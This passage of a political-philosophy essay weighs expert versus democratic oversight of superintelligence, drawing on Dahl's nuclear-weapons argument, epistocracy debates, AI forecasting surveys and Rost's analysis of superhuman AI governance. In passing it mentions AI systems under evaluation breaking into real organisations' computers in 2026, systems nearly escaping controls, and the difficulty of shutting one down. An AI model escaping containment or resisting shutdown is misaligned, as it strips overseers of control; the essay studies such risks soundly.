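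Such a panel would do less well at foreseeing harm, because much of the relevant knowledge belongs to people who are not considered experts. The panel could invite them to give evidence, but it would first have to know whom to invite. Landemore sees this weakness in expert quotas, and a random assembly sitting alongside the panel would reduce it. The panel would also still face Estlund's demographic objection on questions of goals and risk.

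The panel's diversity would also depend on who chose it. Experts choosing other experts might sincerely look for variety but find only the kinds they already recognised. They might, for instance, add a physicist to a group of computer scientists when the group lacked someone who doubted the whole project. One remedy would be to set a technical standard and draw members by lot from everyone who met it, including people who had never worked for a laboratory. This would keep much of the ability without letting existing members choose people like themselves.

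### If the machine decides better

Landemore's answer to epistocracy carries a risk that Estlund's does not. She says the public should rule because it is usually the more reliable judge. If that were the whole case for democracy, the public would lose its claim to rule as soon as a better judge appeared, and a superintelligence could be that judge. It might even run thousands of different search methods at once, which would give it diversity as well as ability.

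Landemore writes in her 2012 essay that this argument need not replace older ones based on equality, consent and freedom. She adds it partly to persuade people who don't already accept those values. For an oversight body, the case for public control has to rely more on the older arguments. A diverse public may be good at noticing what a panel of engineers has missed, which is a reason to include it while people are still deciding. But the public's right to stop a system can't depend on having better judgment if the system's judgment is usually better.

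## Dahl's alternative of experts under democratic control

A government can depend on experts without letting them rule. Robert Dahl tried to work out how to do this for the control of nuclear weapons, the hardest case he knew. In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he had already called it scarcely debatable that democratic processes did not work effectively on atomic energy policy. He published his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* in 1985, and that March he gave a condensed version as a lecture in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985).

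Dahl used "guardianship" to mean rule by a qualified minority whose authority the governed cannot take back. He found the idea in Plato, in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine of the party as vanguard. Brutal regimes have often claimed to be guardians, but he didn't think this refuted the idea, because democratic ideals would fail an equally harsh test. He chose nuclear weapons as his example because the case for guardianship is strongest there, since few policies are as complicated and none could hurt more people. Policy on superintelligence would be similarly complicated and dangerous, so his argument applies fairly well, although he never discussed superintelligence and applying it this way is an inference.

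### What a guardian would have to know

According to Dahl, a guardian must know which ends are good for the community (moral understanding), know how the world works and which means will serve those ends (instrumental knowledge), and have the will to pursue the public good even when it conflicts with their own (virtue). Experts can claim special training only in instrumental knowledge, and Dahl thinks even that claim is weaker than it looks.

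Nuclear planners had to decide, openly or not, whether a nuclear war could ever be right, whether they could justifiably threaten one to prevent it, what they could target, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Even the seemingly technical choice to strike only military targets led to between 10 and 15 million simulated deaths in a war game the German defence ministry ran in 1962. Knowing how missiles work doesn't help anyone decide whether that is acceptable, and Dahl suspected that specialising in such work might even dull a person's moral sense.

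Dahl also saw limits to what specialists know about means. Expertise is narrow, so a person who masters one subject has to neglect others. No single science combines the moral and technical knowledge that governing requires. He suggested testing anyone who claims to have such a science by asking for their policies in a dozen fields and having specialists in each field mark the answers. Finally, many technical judgements rest on hunches about how the world tends to behave. Ordinary people often believe, for example, that whatever can go wrong probably will. Dahl thought experience supported this belief about as well as it supports many findings in social science, even though the belief isn't a scientific law.

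Dahl's main example is the American decision to put several separately targeted warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same, as many critics had predicted using little more than common sense, and arms control became harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to smaller missiles with a single warhead. This shows that specialists can miss something obvious, but it is one case chosen with hindsight, and Dahl doesn't say how many of the critics were specialists.

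Another example is the Football, the locked briefcase with the coded messages a president would use to order a nuclear attack. The official responsible for it from Johnson's presidency to Carter's later wrote that new presidents received at most one memo about its contents and no briefings afterwards, although the contents kept changing. No president could open the briefcase himself, so if the officer carrying it had collapsed, somebody would have had to blow it open.

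Dahl concludes that technocrats should be governed rather than govern. But the nuclear Football is at least as much evidence against elected control as against control by experts. The president was elected and had sole authority to launch, but didn't know what was in the bag. An elected official in charge of a superintelligence could know just as little about how to switch it off.

### A choice with no expert answer

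Dahl asks his audience to choose between two strategies. The first has a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill virtually every American. The second makes war considerably more likely, but the war would kill about a quarter of Americans. He says that this choice has no expert answer and could not have one.

He gives no probabilities, but invented ones show why. If the population is 240 million and the chance of war is 5 per cent under the first strategy and 20 per cent under the second, the expected number of deaths is 12 million under either, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Someone who cares most that the country survives will pick the second, and someone who cares most about avoiding any war will pick the first. If the second strategy carried only a 10 per cent chance of war, it would have half the expected deaths, but choosing it on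 that basis would still require a moral decision that expected deaths are the right thing to count.

Dahl adds that in real cases nobody knows the probabilities more than very vaguely. He says that when uncertainty is combined with a conflict between values, the expert's advantage shrinks until it disappears. This goes too far, because a specialist who could show that the first strategy's risk of war was one in a million would change nearly everyone's choice, though the specialist would still have no right to make that choice for them.

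People deciding whether to launch a superintelligence could face the same kind of choice. Launching now might carry a small risk of killing everyone, while waiting might raise the chance that an engineered disease kills a hundred million people whom the system could have saved.

### Authority lent and authority given away

Rulers chosen for their virtue may stop pursuing the public good. Dahl grants that officials in a democracy abuse their power too, but he objects that people in a democracy only delegate authority, meaning that they grant it for a purpose and can take it back, whereas under guardianship they alienate it, meaning that they give it away permanently. They then have no legal way to recover it, and "their only recourse is revolution".

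The theory of guardianship explains why milder remedies fail. Guardians rule on the grounds that they know better than the public, so they have little reason to treat the public's complaints as evidence of a mistake. Dahl expects them to look down on public opinion as less than knowledge. Subordinates also tend to tell powerful rulers what they want to hear. Since nobody outside the group can legally dismiss its members, a mistake is corrected only if the guardians who made it notice it and choose to fix it.

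Overseers who could use a superintelligence to watch their opponents might detect an uprising before it started, which might make even revolution impossible. Giving authority away could then be permanent in a stricter sense than Dahl had in mind.

The public can delegate power without approving each decision, as it does with central banks, but delegation requires more than a legal right to take that power back. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy* quotes Dahl on citizens who know too little to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate. He says that these citizens have in practice alienated their authority, and that the outward forms of democracy then cover "a de facto regime of guardianship".

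By that standard, democracies with nuclear weapons may already have gone a long way towards guardianship. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, a small group of military, scientific and bureaucratic experts makes day-to-day nuclear policy in every nuclear-armed state, and parliaments and courts have little say. An elected legislature could lose control of a superintelligence in the same way, without repealing any laws, if its members no longer understood what they were authorising. Dahl treats this as a matter of degree, which seems right, since no public fully understands what it delegates.

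Dahl also makes a more general argument for democracy. In the worst case, an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people, but an imperfect authoritarian government is abominable. In the best case, democracy is still better, because everyone shares in the freedom to make the laws. A people that makes its own mistakes can also learn from them.

Some of Dahl's argument is less convincing for a superintelligence. People can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone, and if both democracy and rule by experts could end in extinction, comparing their worst cases doesn't favour either. The argument is more convincing for mistakes that people survive, such as giving the superintelligence bad goals or reserving its benefits for one country. The public can correct these if it can still replace its overseers, but if it has given that authority away, it has to hope that the overseers will correct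 them.

### Electing able rulers

Dahl says little in the lecture about how a democracy would get competent people into office. Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, argue that elections can do this without the insult Estlund objects to. They think representatives rule over the people who elected them, and that it is a mistake to pretend otherwise. They consider a well-designed representative democracy a kind of epistocracy.

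It can produce competent rulers in two ways. The first, which they call the treatment model, relies on the incentives that come with holding office. A legislator's vote is far more likely to decide the result than a citizen's vote in a referendum, so the legislator has more reason to study the question. A legislator who wants to be re-elected also has a reason to consider other people's welfare. These incentives would improve almost anyone's decisions, so nobody has to claim that the winners were already wiser than their neighbours, a comparison that Estlund calls invidious.

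The second, the selection model, does assume that some candidates are better than others. Voters keep officials when things go well and remove them when things go badly. If the members of a governing group share a bias, their results should be worse, and voters can replace them with people who don't share it. Voters on the losing side may still disagree about who is competent, but they would disagree about policy in a referendum too, and they can try again at the next election.

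Landa and Pevnick stress that regular turnover isn't enough. They imagine a country that gives everyone an IQ test every four years and lets only the top tenth vote. Its ruling group would keep changing, but the same objections would apply. An election differs if anyone can stand and everyone can vote.

They also think voters have the easier job, because it is easier to notice that the economy is doing badly than to know how to fix it. Voters don't have to watch closely, as long as officials know that the press could easily expose them. But they are describing well-designed institutions, and they admit that elections in large countries may favour people who are ambitious, shameless and rich.

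The treatment model counts against a closed oversight body. Members of a small panel have good reason to study the issues, but Landa and Pevnick suspect that giving people so much influence without accountability may be worse than giving them neither, because a decisive vote is also more tempting to misuse. They point out that assemblies chosen purely by lottery have the same weakness, which is a problem for Landemore's proposal.

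The selection model is harder to apply, because voters can remove bad overseers only if bad oversight produces visibly bad results. Overseers who ran a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. Voters who judged by results would probably re-elect them. Elections would work better if the overseers had to publish near misses, such as a system that almost escaped its controls, and if outsiders could check the reports.

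Term limits are another difficulty. Landa and Pevnick oppose them because they force voters to give up good officials along with bad ones. That is a real drawback, but it may be worth accepting for people who direct a superintelligence, since in ten years they could make themselves impossible to remove.

### How recent work on AI divides the task

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) divide alignment, the task of making AI systems behave as they should, into the technical problem of how to build constraints into a system and the normative problem of what those constraints should be. They complain that people often confuse the two, for instance by treating training on human ratings as a democratic way to choose an AI's values. Such training only puts values into the system, and the ratings could come from either a panel of philosophers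 or the whole affected public.

Steingrüber and Baum call an approach epistocratic if it lets moral theories or moral experts answer the normative question, so their epistocrats are not engineers. Dahl doubted that governments had moral experts. Steingrüber and Baum argue more cautiously that we don't know which moral theory is correct, or even whether one is, so no expert can simply prove that a constraint is right. Democrats hope that a fair political procedure can justify the constraint instead.

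Democratic control is difficult to justify because democratic procedures rest on values such as equality, which some people reject, and the few principles that everyone accepts may not be specific enough to guide a machine. Experts also have methods for acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be true. The case for democratic control therefore depends largely on whether the AI coerces people. An AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces nobody who can easily use a different assistant or go to the shop, but it might if everyone had to shop through it. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that many cases call for both expert judgement and public participation, together with safeguards against monopoly.

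If only one superintelligence existed, nobody could switch to another, and even if there were several, nobody could opt out of the risk that one of them kills everyone. A small group that used a superintelligence to impose its values and risks on others would therefore need a justification much more than the maker of a shopping assistant does.

Others divide the work similarly. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which deals with AI in public spaces, would give residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work within those limits. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, respond to the technocratic objection that laypeople shouldn't decide technical matters. They agree, just as nobody wants an amateur to diagnose an illness, but argue that many apparently technical decisions, such as which data to collect or which goal to specify,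 depend heavily on values. They also cite citizens' assemblies that reached informed decisions on complicated subjects with help from experts.

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework measures how much power an organisation has handed over to the public. At level 0 the organisation decides alone. At level 1 the public advises it. At level 2 the public writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it. At level 3 the public's decision is binding. At level 4 certain events automatically start a binding process, and at level 5 the public also decides when and how these processes happen. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment with publicly chosen principles for an AI at about level 1, because the company decided what to do with the results.

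In the framework, power starts with a company or government, which passes some of it to the public, whereas Dahl has the public delegate it. The direction matters because whoever delegates power can usually take it back. A company could make a public vote binding for two years and then decline to renew it, and even at level 3 the company chooses when to hold the vote and what to ask. Lazar and Pascal would call most of this public input, since the company still sets the agenda. Level 5 comes closest to public control, but somebody still has to decide which subjects it covers. The public would be the one delegating only if a law gave it authority that the company could not withdraw.

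### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that wider participation does not answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices. In his view, it is also morally short-sighted, creates problems of its own, and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompted those calls. He would rather democratize the agencies and officials that already carry out collective decisions.

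The objection about duplication is strong. A country with a parliament, courts and regulators already has ways to control dangerous products. Adding a citizens' forum could confuse people about who was responsible, and a regulator could use it to avoid blame. The burden of taking part could also fall unfairly. A retired lawyer can spend six weekends discussing AI more easily than a nurse who works nights, so the forum might represent people like the lawyer better.

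Some supporters of participation concede part of this. *Power to the People?* (2022) says that participation is not the best way to settle matters that belong to democratic institutions and the law, and warns that rulers can take over participatory bodies to make themselves look legitimate, as colonial governments did. On cost, *The urban right to AI* replies that cities should compare the expense of participation with the expense of harmful systems, and spend more where the risk is higher. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) argues that eight common sceptical arguments are plausible at first but mistaken.

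Himmelreich's argument weakens the case for Landemore's assemblies more than it weakens Dahl's position. Dahl wants the public to be able to recover its authority, and an elected legislature with a capable agency might be enough for that. Dahl's argument and Himmelreich's remedy are compatible, and could support the same law.

The objection about legitimacy may be right for a product that customers can refuse, but it is less persuasive for a superintelligence, which could affect everyone whether they agreed or not. The objection about duplication depends on existing institutions having real control. In the United States in late 2026, the federal scheme for testing frontier models is voluntary, so a public body with binding powers would duplicate very little. Himmelreich gives a good reason to build those powers into ordinary government before setting up new forums, but not a reason to leave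 them with companies.

### Experts who write the options

In Dahl's division of labour, the public decides what it wants and how much risk it will accept, and experts work out how to achieve it. But experts can influence the result by how they describe the choices.

Dahl reports an experiment in which the wording of a choice changed what people chose. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them, while another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. When the same programmes are described in different but logically equivalent words, for example by saying that 400 people will die under the first, most choose the second. Sophisticated respondents change their minds as often as naive ones. An oversight body could likewise describe the same launch as 99.9 per cent safe or as carrying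 a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people.

Experts can also leave options out. If they ask an assembly to choose between launching a system this month, in six months or next year, the assembly can choose the date but not whether to launch. The experts might do this without meaning to mislead, because people who have spent ten years building a system may not see cancelling it as a serious option.

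Landa and Pevnick raise two further problems for any scheme in which citizens choose ends and officials choose means. First, citizens may be unable to tell whether officials pursued the chosen end. If voters ask for the smallest possible racial wealth gap and officials narrow it only a little, it takes expertise to check their claim that nothing more was possible. Second, means can matter as much as ends. Landa and Pevnick imagine voters who ask for fewer innocent deaths and get a law that bans both handguns and abortion. A superintelligence given the same instruction could find thousands of such measures.

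There are several partial solutions to this problem. The public's representatives could have the right to demand options that the experts did not propose, including not launching at all. They could hear from rival teams, with at least one paid to argue against the launch, and require every risk to be stated in more than one way. They could also require their own approval for some means, such as any action that would kill people or remove a legal right. Lazar and Pascal want a well-funded public alternative to private AI research, which would give governments access to specialists whose jobs didn't depend on the companies.

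These measures make it harder for one group to control how the problem is described. They work best when experts disagree, because laypeople can then hear the strongest objections to each side. They help much less when every available expert has made the same mistake.

### When there is no time to ask

Nuclear weapons also show how an emergency can move power away from elected officials. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) reports that President Eisenhower authorised certain military commanders to launch a strike if he were unavailable. Without that authorisation, an enemy could have prevented any response by killing the president. But it meant that unelected commanders could have started a nuclear war.

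A superintelligence might do serious damage in minutes. No assembly could meet in that time, and even a president might be unavailable. Ovadya and colleagues accept that the need for emergency responses counts against the higher levels of their framework, but they add that people can design a process in advance for urgent situations that recur. The public could therefore decide beforehand which signs of danger require a shutdown, who may order one, and how soon an elected body must review it.

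This would still be delegation in Dahl's sense, as long as the engineer on duty could only stop the system, and only for a day or two. The terms would also have to be clear. Dahl quotes the strategist Paul Bracken's warning that in a nuclear war, vague delegation of authority, or even a rumour of it, could set off a frenzy of launches. If several officials each thought they might be in charge of a superintelligence, one could restart it just after another had stopped it.

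The people on duty would also need practice. Lazar and Pascal argue from decades of research on automation that automating a task and then relying on humans to step in at critical moments is doomed to fail. Regular drills with real shutdowns might make failure less likely. They would also show whether hospitals and power grids could cope without the system.

Rules agreed in advance cannot cover every case, and secrecy can make them harder to agree on. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, by Sterre van Buuren, lists the limits of advance agreement, secrecy, and the concentration of power in executives among the conflicts between nuclear weapons and democracy. Van Buuren concludes that no view of what nuclear strategy requires makes nuclear weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. A government might similarly refuse to publish its plan for shutting down a superintelligent system because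 an enemy, or the system itself, could use it. One compromise would be for a committee of legislators to approve the plan in secret, while the public knew who sat on the committee and could vote them out.

The hardest emergency is one in which stopping isn't the safe choice. A hostile government might be hours from launching its own system, and the overseers might believe that only launching theirs immediately could prevent a disaster. The public could forbid such a launch and accept the danger from the rival, or allow it and accept the risk that a few people would act on a false alarm. By Dahl's reasoning, that choice isn't the engineers' to make, so the public or its representatives would have to make it before the emergency began.

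## Whether competent overseers can be identified

An epistocrat has to identify competent people before giving them power. Dahl's elected officials must do the same when they choose which experts to hire. If nobody can tell who is competent, both plans have a serious problem, though the officials can at least dismiss experts who turn out to be bad at the job.

### What a test would have to measure

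In Brennan's account, a competent voter reasons well, follows current events and knows some social science. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, objects that an electorate with all these qualities could still vote to impose racial segregation or to take the property of everyone who had failed the exam. Brennan himself counts immoral and corrupt juries as incompetent. Kogelmann therefore also requires competent voters to know which policies are morally permissible and to be motivated to vote accordingly.

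A simple inference from this list is that a member of an oversight body would have to reason well about probabilities, keep up with what AI systems can do, understand how engineers test them, recognise a goal that it would be wrong to pursue, and vote against that goal even if pursuing it would make the member rich. An exam could cover reasoning and technical knowledge. Kogelmann thinks it could partly cover moral knowledge too, by testing how well candidates reason about moral problems rather than which answers they give, since moral experts disagree about the answers. But an exam can't detect motives, because a candidate who wants power for bad reasons will claim to want it for good ones.

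Examiners could instead look for behaviour that usually goes with good motives, such as volunteering. Kogelmann replies that such behaviour stops being a reliable sign of good motives once power depends on it. Suppose a city has 1,000 volunteers, and 900 of them volunteer out of kindness. The city then makes volunteering a condition of voting, and 2,000 more people sign up only to get the vote. The share who volunteer out of kindness falls from 90 to 30 per cent.

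The same could happen to any sign of good faith that an oversight body looked for. If the body favoured engineers who had resigned from a laboratory over safety, ambitious engineers would have a reason to resign. An expensive sign, such as giving up millions of dollars in shares, would be harder to fake, but an ambitious person might think a seat on a body that directs a superintelligence was worth far more.

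Brennan could point to his evidence that people rarely vote selfishly, but Kogelmann checked the studies Brennan cites and found that several attribute people's views to party loyalty or racial prejudice, which aren't moral motives either.

The philosopher Piero Moraro argues that voters can be altruistic at little risk to themselves because one vote almost never decides an election, so their altruism should fade as the electorate shrinks. Kogelmann thinks an epistocracy would still have too many voters for this to matter. He cites an experiment in which a one-in-eleven chance of casting the deciding vote was low enough for some otherwise selfish people to vote morally. His answer doesn't apply to a panel of nine. If each of the other eight members is equally likely to vote either way, they will split four to four about 27 per cent of the time, and the ninth member will decide. That is about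 three times the chance in the experiment, so people who would vote morally in an election might vote more selfishly on the panel.

### Knowledge and dogmatism

Even the part of competence that an exam can measure may not correlate with good judgement. Paul Gunn's *Against Epistocracy* (2019) argues that Brennan never explains why experts would avoid mistakes as damaging as those of ordinary voters. Gunn points to the link between political knowledge and dogmatism, and to the frequent disagreements among social scientists. Brennan replied in *Paul Gunn’s Forthcoming Hatchet Job in Critical Review* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2019) that he doesn't recognize the positions Gunn attributes to him. Whether Gunn misread Brennan doesn't affect the evidence about dogmatism.

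Hannon (2022), in *Are knowledgeable voters better voters?*, reports that the people who know most about politics tend to be the most partisan, and that partisanship tends to corrupt political thinking. Some of the evidence comes from experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. They gave people a 17-question quiz on politics, including what majority Congress needs to override a veto, and compared the top half with the bottom half. The top half were more likely to seek out arguments for their own side and put more effort into attacking arguments for the other side, and their views ended up further apart.

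*Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (Gibbons, 2022) argues that critics have read too much into such results. Scoring in the top half on a general quiz doesn't make anyone an expert, and an Italian study measured knowledge with only three questions. Knowledge may not cause the bias, since people who are already partisan have more reason to learn about politics. Taber and Lodge also warned against admiring the less informed, who they thought showed less bias because they lacked the motivation and ability to defend their views. The bottom and middle thirds of their sample held views about as extreme as the top third's.

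Gibbons concedes that he can't show that real experts are less biased, though he mentions suggestive evidence that the very best-informed citizens resist partisan influence better than others. Neither side has tested the kind of people who might oversee a superintelligence, but they could be biased too. For example, a researcher who has spent ten years warning the public about superintelligence, or ten years mocking the warnings, has a reputation to protect when a surprising test result comes in.

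The disagreement Gunn describes also makes it harder to write an exam. Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, argues that there is no uncontroversial social-scientific knowledge, which would leave examiners without an agreed set of answers. That seems too strong for AI, where examiners could test mathematics and knowledge of how existing models work. But they would most want to know whether a candidate could predict how a system would behave outside its tests, and nobody can mark that answer until someone runs the system. Somin (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Epistocracy*, suggests that the biggest shortcoming of epistocracy may be that we don't know enough to make it work well, which is particularly plausible for the oversight of superintelligence.

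### How well AI experts agree and predict

Forecasts are one of the few ways to check experts' judgement about AI against what later happens. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are people who forecast very accurately in earlier tournaments. When the panel began in 2025, it included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

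The table gives median forecasts from the survey of April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defines AGI more strictly than Lazar and Pascal do. Under its definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

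| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year this will happen, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year an AI will first succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest task at which an AI will succeed 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

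Experts disagree a lot despite the similar medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, if AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert sees a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2039 and a one-in-four chance that it will come after 2065.

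The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario its members published in 2025, superintelligence arrives within three years. They use METR's measurements to forecast when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their timelines have become slightly shorter. An examiner would fail either these forecasters or most of the panel, depending on whether the examiner treated the panel's median or the group's forecast as the right answer.

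Experts can also agree about a measurement and disagree about what it means. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would happen if AI greatly sped up AI research. METR wanted to find where they disagreed most. Some people expect such an acceleration to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic.

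The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of researchers, the median forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For machines that could do every occupation, it was 2116, even though an occupation is only a collection of tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must also use judgement to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that a question put to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel used such an aggressive baseline scenario that the answers are hard to interpret.

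The experts' record so far suggests that they expect too little progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 per cent. The institute concluded that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. But GPT-5.2 reached that score by solving 5 of 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved three of those five.

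The institute found similar underestimates on three older benchmarks. Experts did a little better in the 2026 survey. They expected AI to reach 3.4-hour tasks by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so AI had nearly reached the forecast with more than seven months left.

These forecasting mistakes suggest that experts left to set the timetable might prepare for dangerous systems too late. They don't prove that the same experts would misread a safety test, because predicting how fast AI will improve is different from judging whether a particular system is safe.

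Expertise didn't make people noticeably better at forecasting either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. This is an argument for choosing some overseers by their forecasting record instead of their qualifications. But nobody yet knows whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over longer periods. The institute hopes to answer that question as more results come in, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

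A forecasting record provides very little evidence of who is right about rare disasters. Suppose one candidate puts the chance that a system causes a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year, and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent if the first candidate is right and 99 per cent if the second is. Someone who initially thought them equally likely to be right should favour the second by only about 52 to 48 after those ten years.

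The tests that overseers would rely on are also falling behind AI systems. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by METR's easier standard, which requires success only half the time. The leading laboratories' test arrangements also failed in 2026, when AI systems under evaluation broke into the computers of real organisations. If testers can't reliably measure or contain today's systems, it is hard to see how an examiner could certify that someone is competent to judge a far stronger one.

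### Excluding the plainly unfit

An epistocrat can accept all this and still defend a test. The test may not find the best judges, but it can exclude people who can't follow the evidence or who ignore it. Kogelmann considers this the most promising reply to his argument. He answers that a system should be judged by how often it makes unjust decisions, not by how many causes of injustice it removes.

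Suppose a town makes ten unjust decisions a year, six because voters are ignorant and four because they are selfish. Limiting the vote to people who pass an exam eliminates the ignorance, but everyone who passes comes from the same wealthy neighbourhood, and selfish decisions rise to twelve, so the town makes more unjust decisions than before. Kogelmann claims only that we lack the evidence to say which system would be more just, not that this would happen.

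He thinks it could happen because people without a vote can't threaten politicians at the next election. Even a group that rarely votes has some protection, because it might turn out in large numbers. This counts against a voter exam much more than against an exam for an oversight body. If the body's members are appointed by officials whom voters can remove, a farmer who fails to qualify for one of its nine seats can still help elect or remove those officials.

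A minimum standard therefore seems reasonable for members who judge safety. Someone who can't tell a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-1,000 risk could do great harm in that job, and rejecting them does little harm if enough other candidates remain. But meeting the standard would show only that a candidate wasn't plainly unfit.

Gibbons points out that a small body can afford better tests than an electorate can. Examiners could check how each candidate responds to evidence against their own views and whether they can state an opponent's case fairly. This would be too expensive for a hundred million voters but not for a few hundred candidates. The tests would probably catch some stubborn people, though a clever candidate could be fair-minded during the test and stop afterward.

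A panel of individually rational people can also reason badly together. Gibbons gives the example of scientists who defend their theories dogmatically and so keep a good theory alive until the evidence for it improves. An oversight body that excluded every stubborn candidate might likewise lose the only member who would have kept asking about an odd test result.

Gibbons also recommends relying on institutions with good records. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that appointed city treasurers manage money better than elected ones. Nobody has a record of overseeing a superintelligence, so the first overseers would have to qualify in some other way. Their experience with weaker systems would be relevant, but it might make them overconfident.

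### When nobody can follow the system's reasoning

All these tests assume that a competent person could understand the system well enough to oversee it. Rost questions a similar assumption that he argues theories of government make, a "cognitive comparability" between rulers and ruled, meaning that their minds work in roughly similar ways. Citizens may not know what a central banker knows, but they or their representatives can follow an explanation and notice when inflation is too high.

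Rost imagines giving an AI far more capable than any person authority over a limited area of government, and judges the arrangement on six dimensions:

- **Legitimacy:** whether citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions.
- **Accountability:** whether anyone can make it explain itself and penalise it for failure.
- **Corrigibility:** whether people can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** whether the people it governs can effectively contest what it does.
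- **Subsidiarity:** whether it handles only the problems that lower levels of government can't.
- **Resilience:** whether the rest of government can cope if it fails.

He finds that four would fail because of the gap in ability, however well people designed the AI. Legitimacy fails because citizens couldn't judge reasons they couldn't understand. Non-domination fails because people couldn't effectively challenge an agent so much more capable than they are. Subsidiarity fails because legislatures would be under constant pressure to widen the AI's role. Resilience fails because the government would depend on a single system.

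Rost thinks better institutions might fix the last two. Courts could enforce limits on the AI's role, and several systems could check one another. He believes that fixing the failures of legitimacy and non-domination would require new political theory. He thinks technical progress might solve accountability and corrigibility, which are also unsolved.

His most important claim is that checks which normally work separately would fail together. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a legislature, which can change its leaders. With the AI, people would need to be able to evaluate it in order to understand its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions. Suppose three checks each miss one serious error in ten. One error in a thousand gets past all three if they fail independently, but one in ten does if they always fail together.

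Rost says existing institutions get mixed results on the standards he borrowed from democratic theory, which suggests that he didn't choose them to make a superhuman ruler fail. He also distinguishes opaque reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people couldn't follow even with full access. If a superintelligence's reasoning were only opaque, the problem of legitimacy would become the engineering problem of building those tools.

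Rost discusses an AI that governs, so applying his argument to human overseers is an inference. His distinction between opaque and incomprehensible systems helps show whether the argument counts against experts as much as laypeople. If the system is only opaque, experts keep a large advantage, because they can build and use tools that reveal its reasoning. If it is incomprehensible, experts and laypeople will both have to judge it mainly by its results. Experts might still be better at noticing a rigged measurement or checking that a power switch works. But they would no longer understand the system's decisions, and experts who wrongly believed they did might be more dangerous than laypeople who recognized their own ignorance.

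The public is better placed to judge the overseers, because they are human and citizens can question them, compare their explanations and replace them. That changes if the overseers begin to rely on the system's advice. An overseer who approves a launch on the system's recommendation, but can't explain that recommendation, has no real reasons to give the public. Checks on the overseers could then also fail together.

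### Experts with something to gain

Overseers recruited from the laboratories may still own shares in them or hope to work there again. Suppose an engineer would want $10,000 to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. If a launch exposes everyone to that risk but adds $1 million to the value of her shares, she gains far more than the $10,000 she would want, while people who own no shares face the same risk without that gain.

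An employee's interest in her company doesn't prove that her judgement is wrong, and there is some evidence that working in the industry doesn't distort forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between experts from industry and other experts. But an employee risks very little by forecasting progress, while she could lose a lot of money and most of her friends by voting to delay her company's launch.

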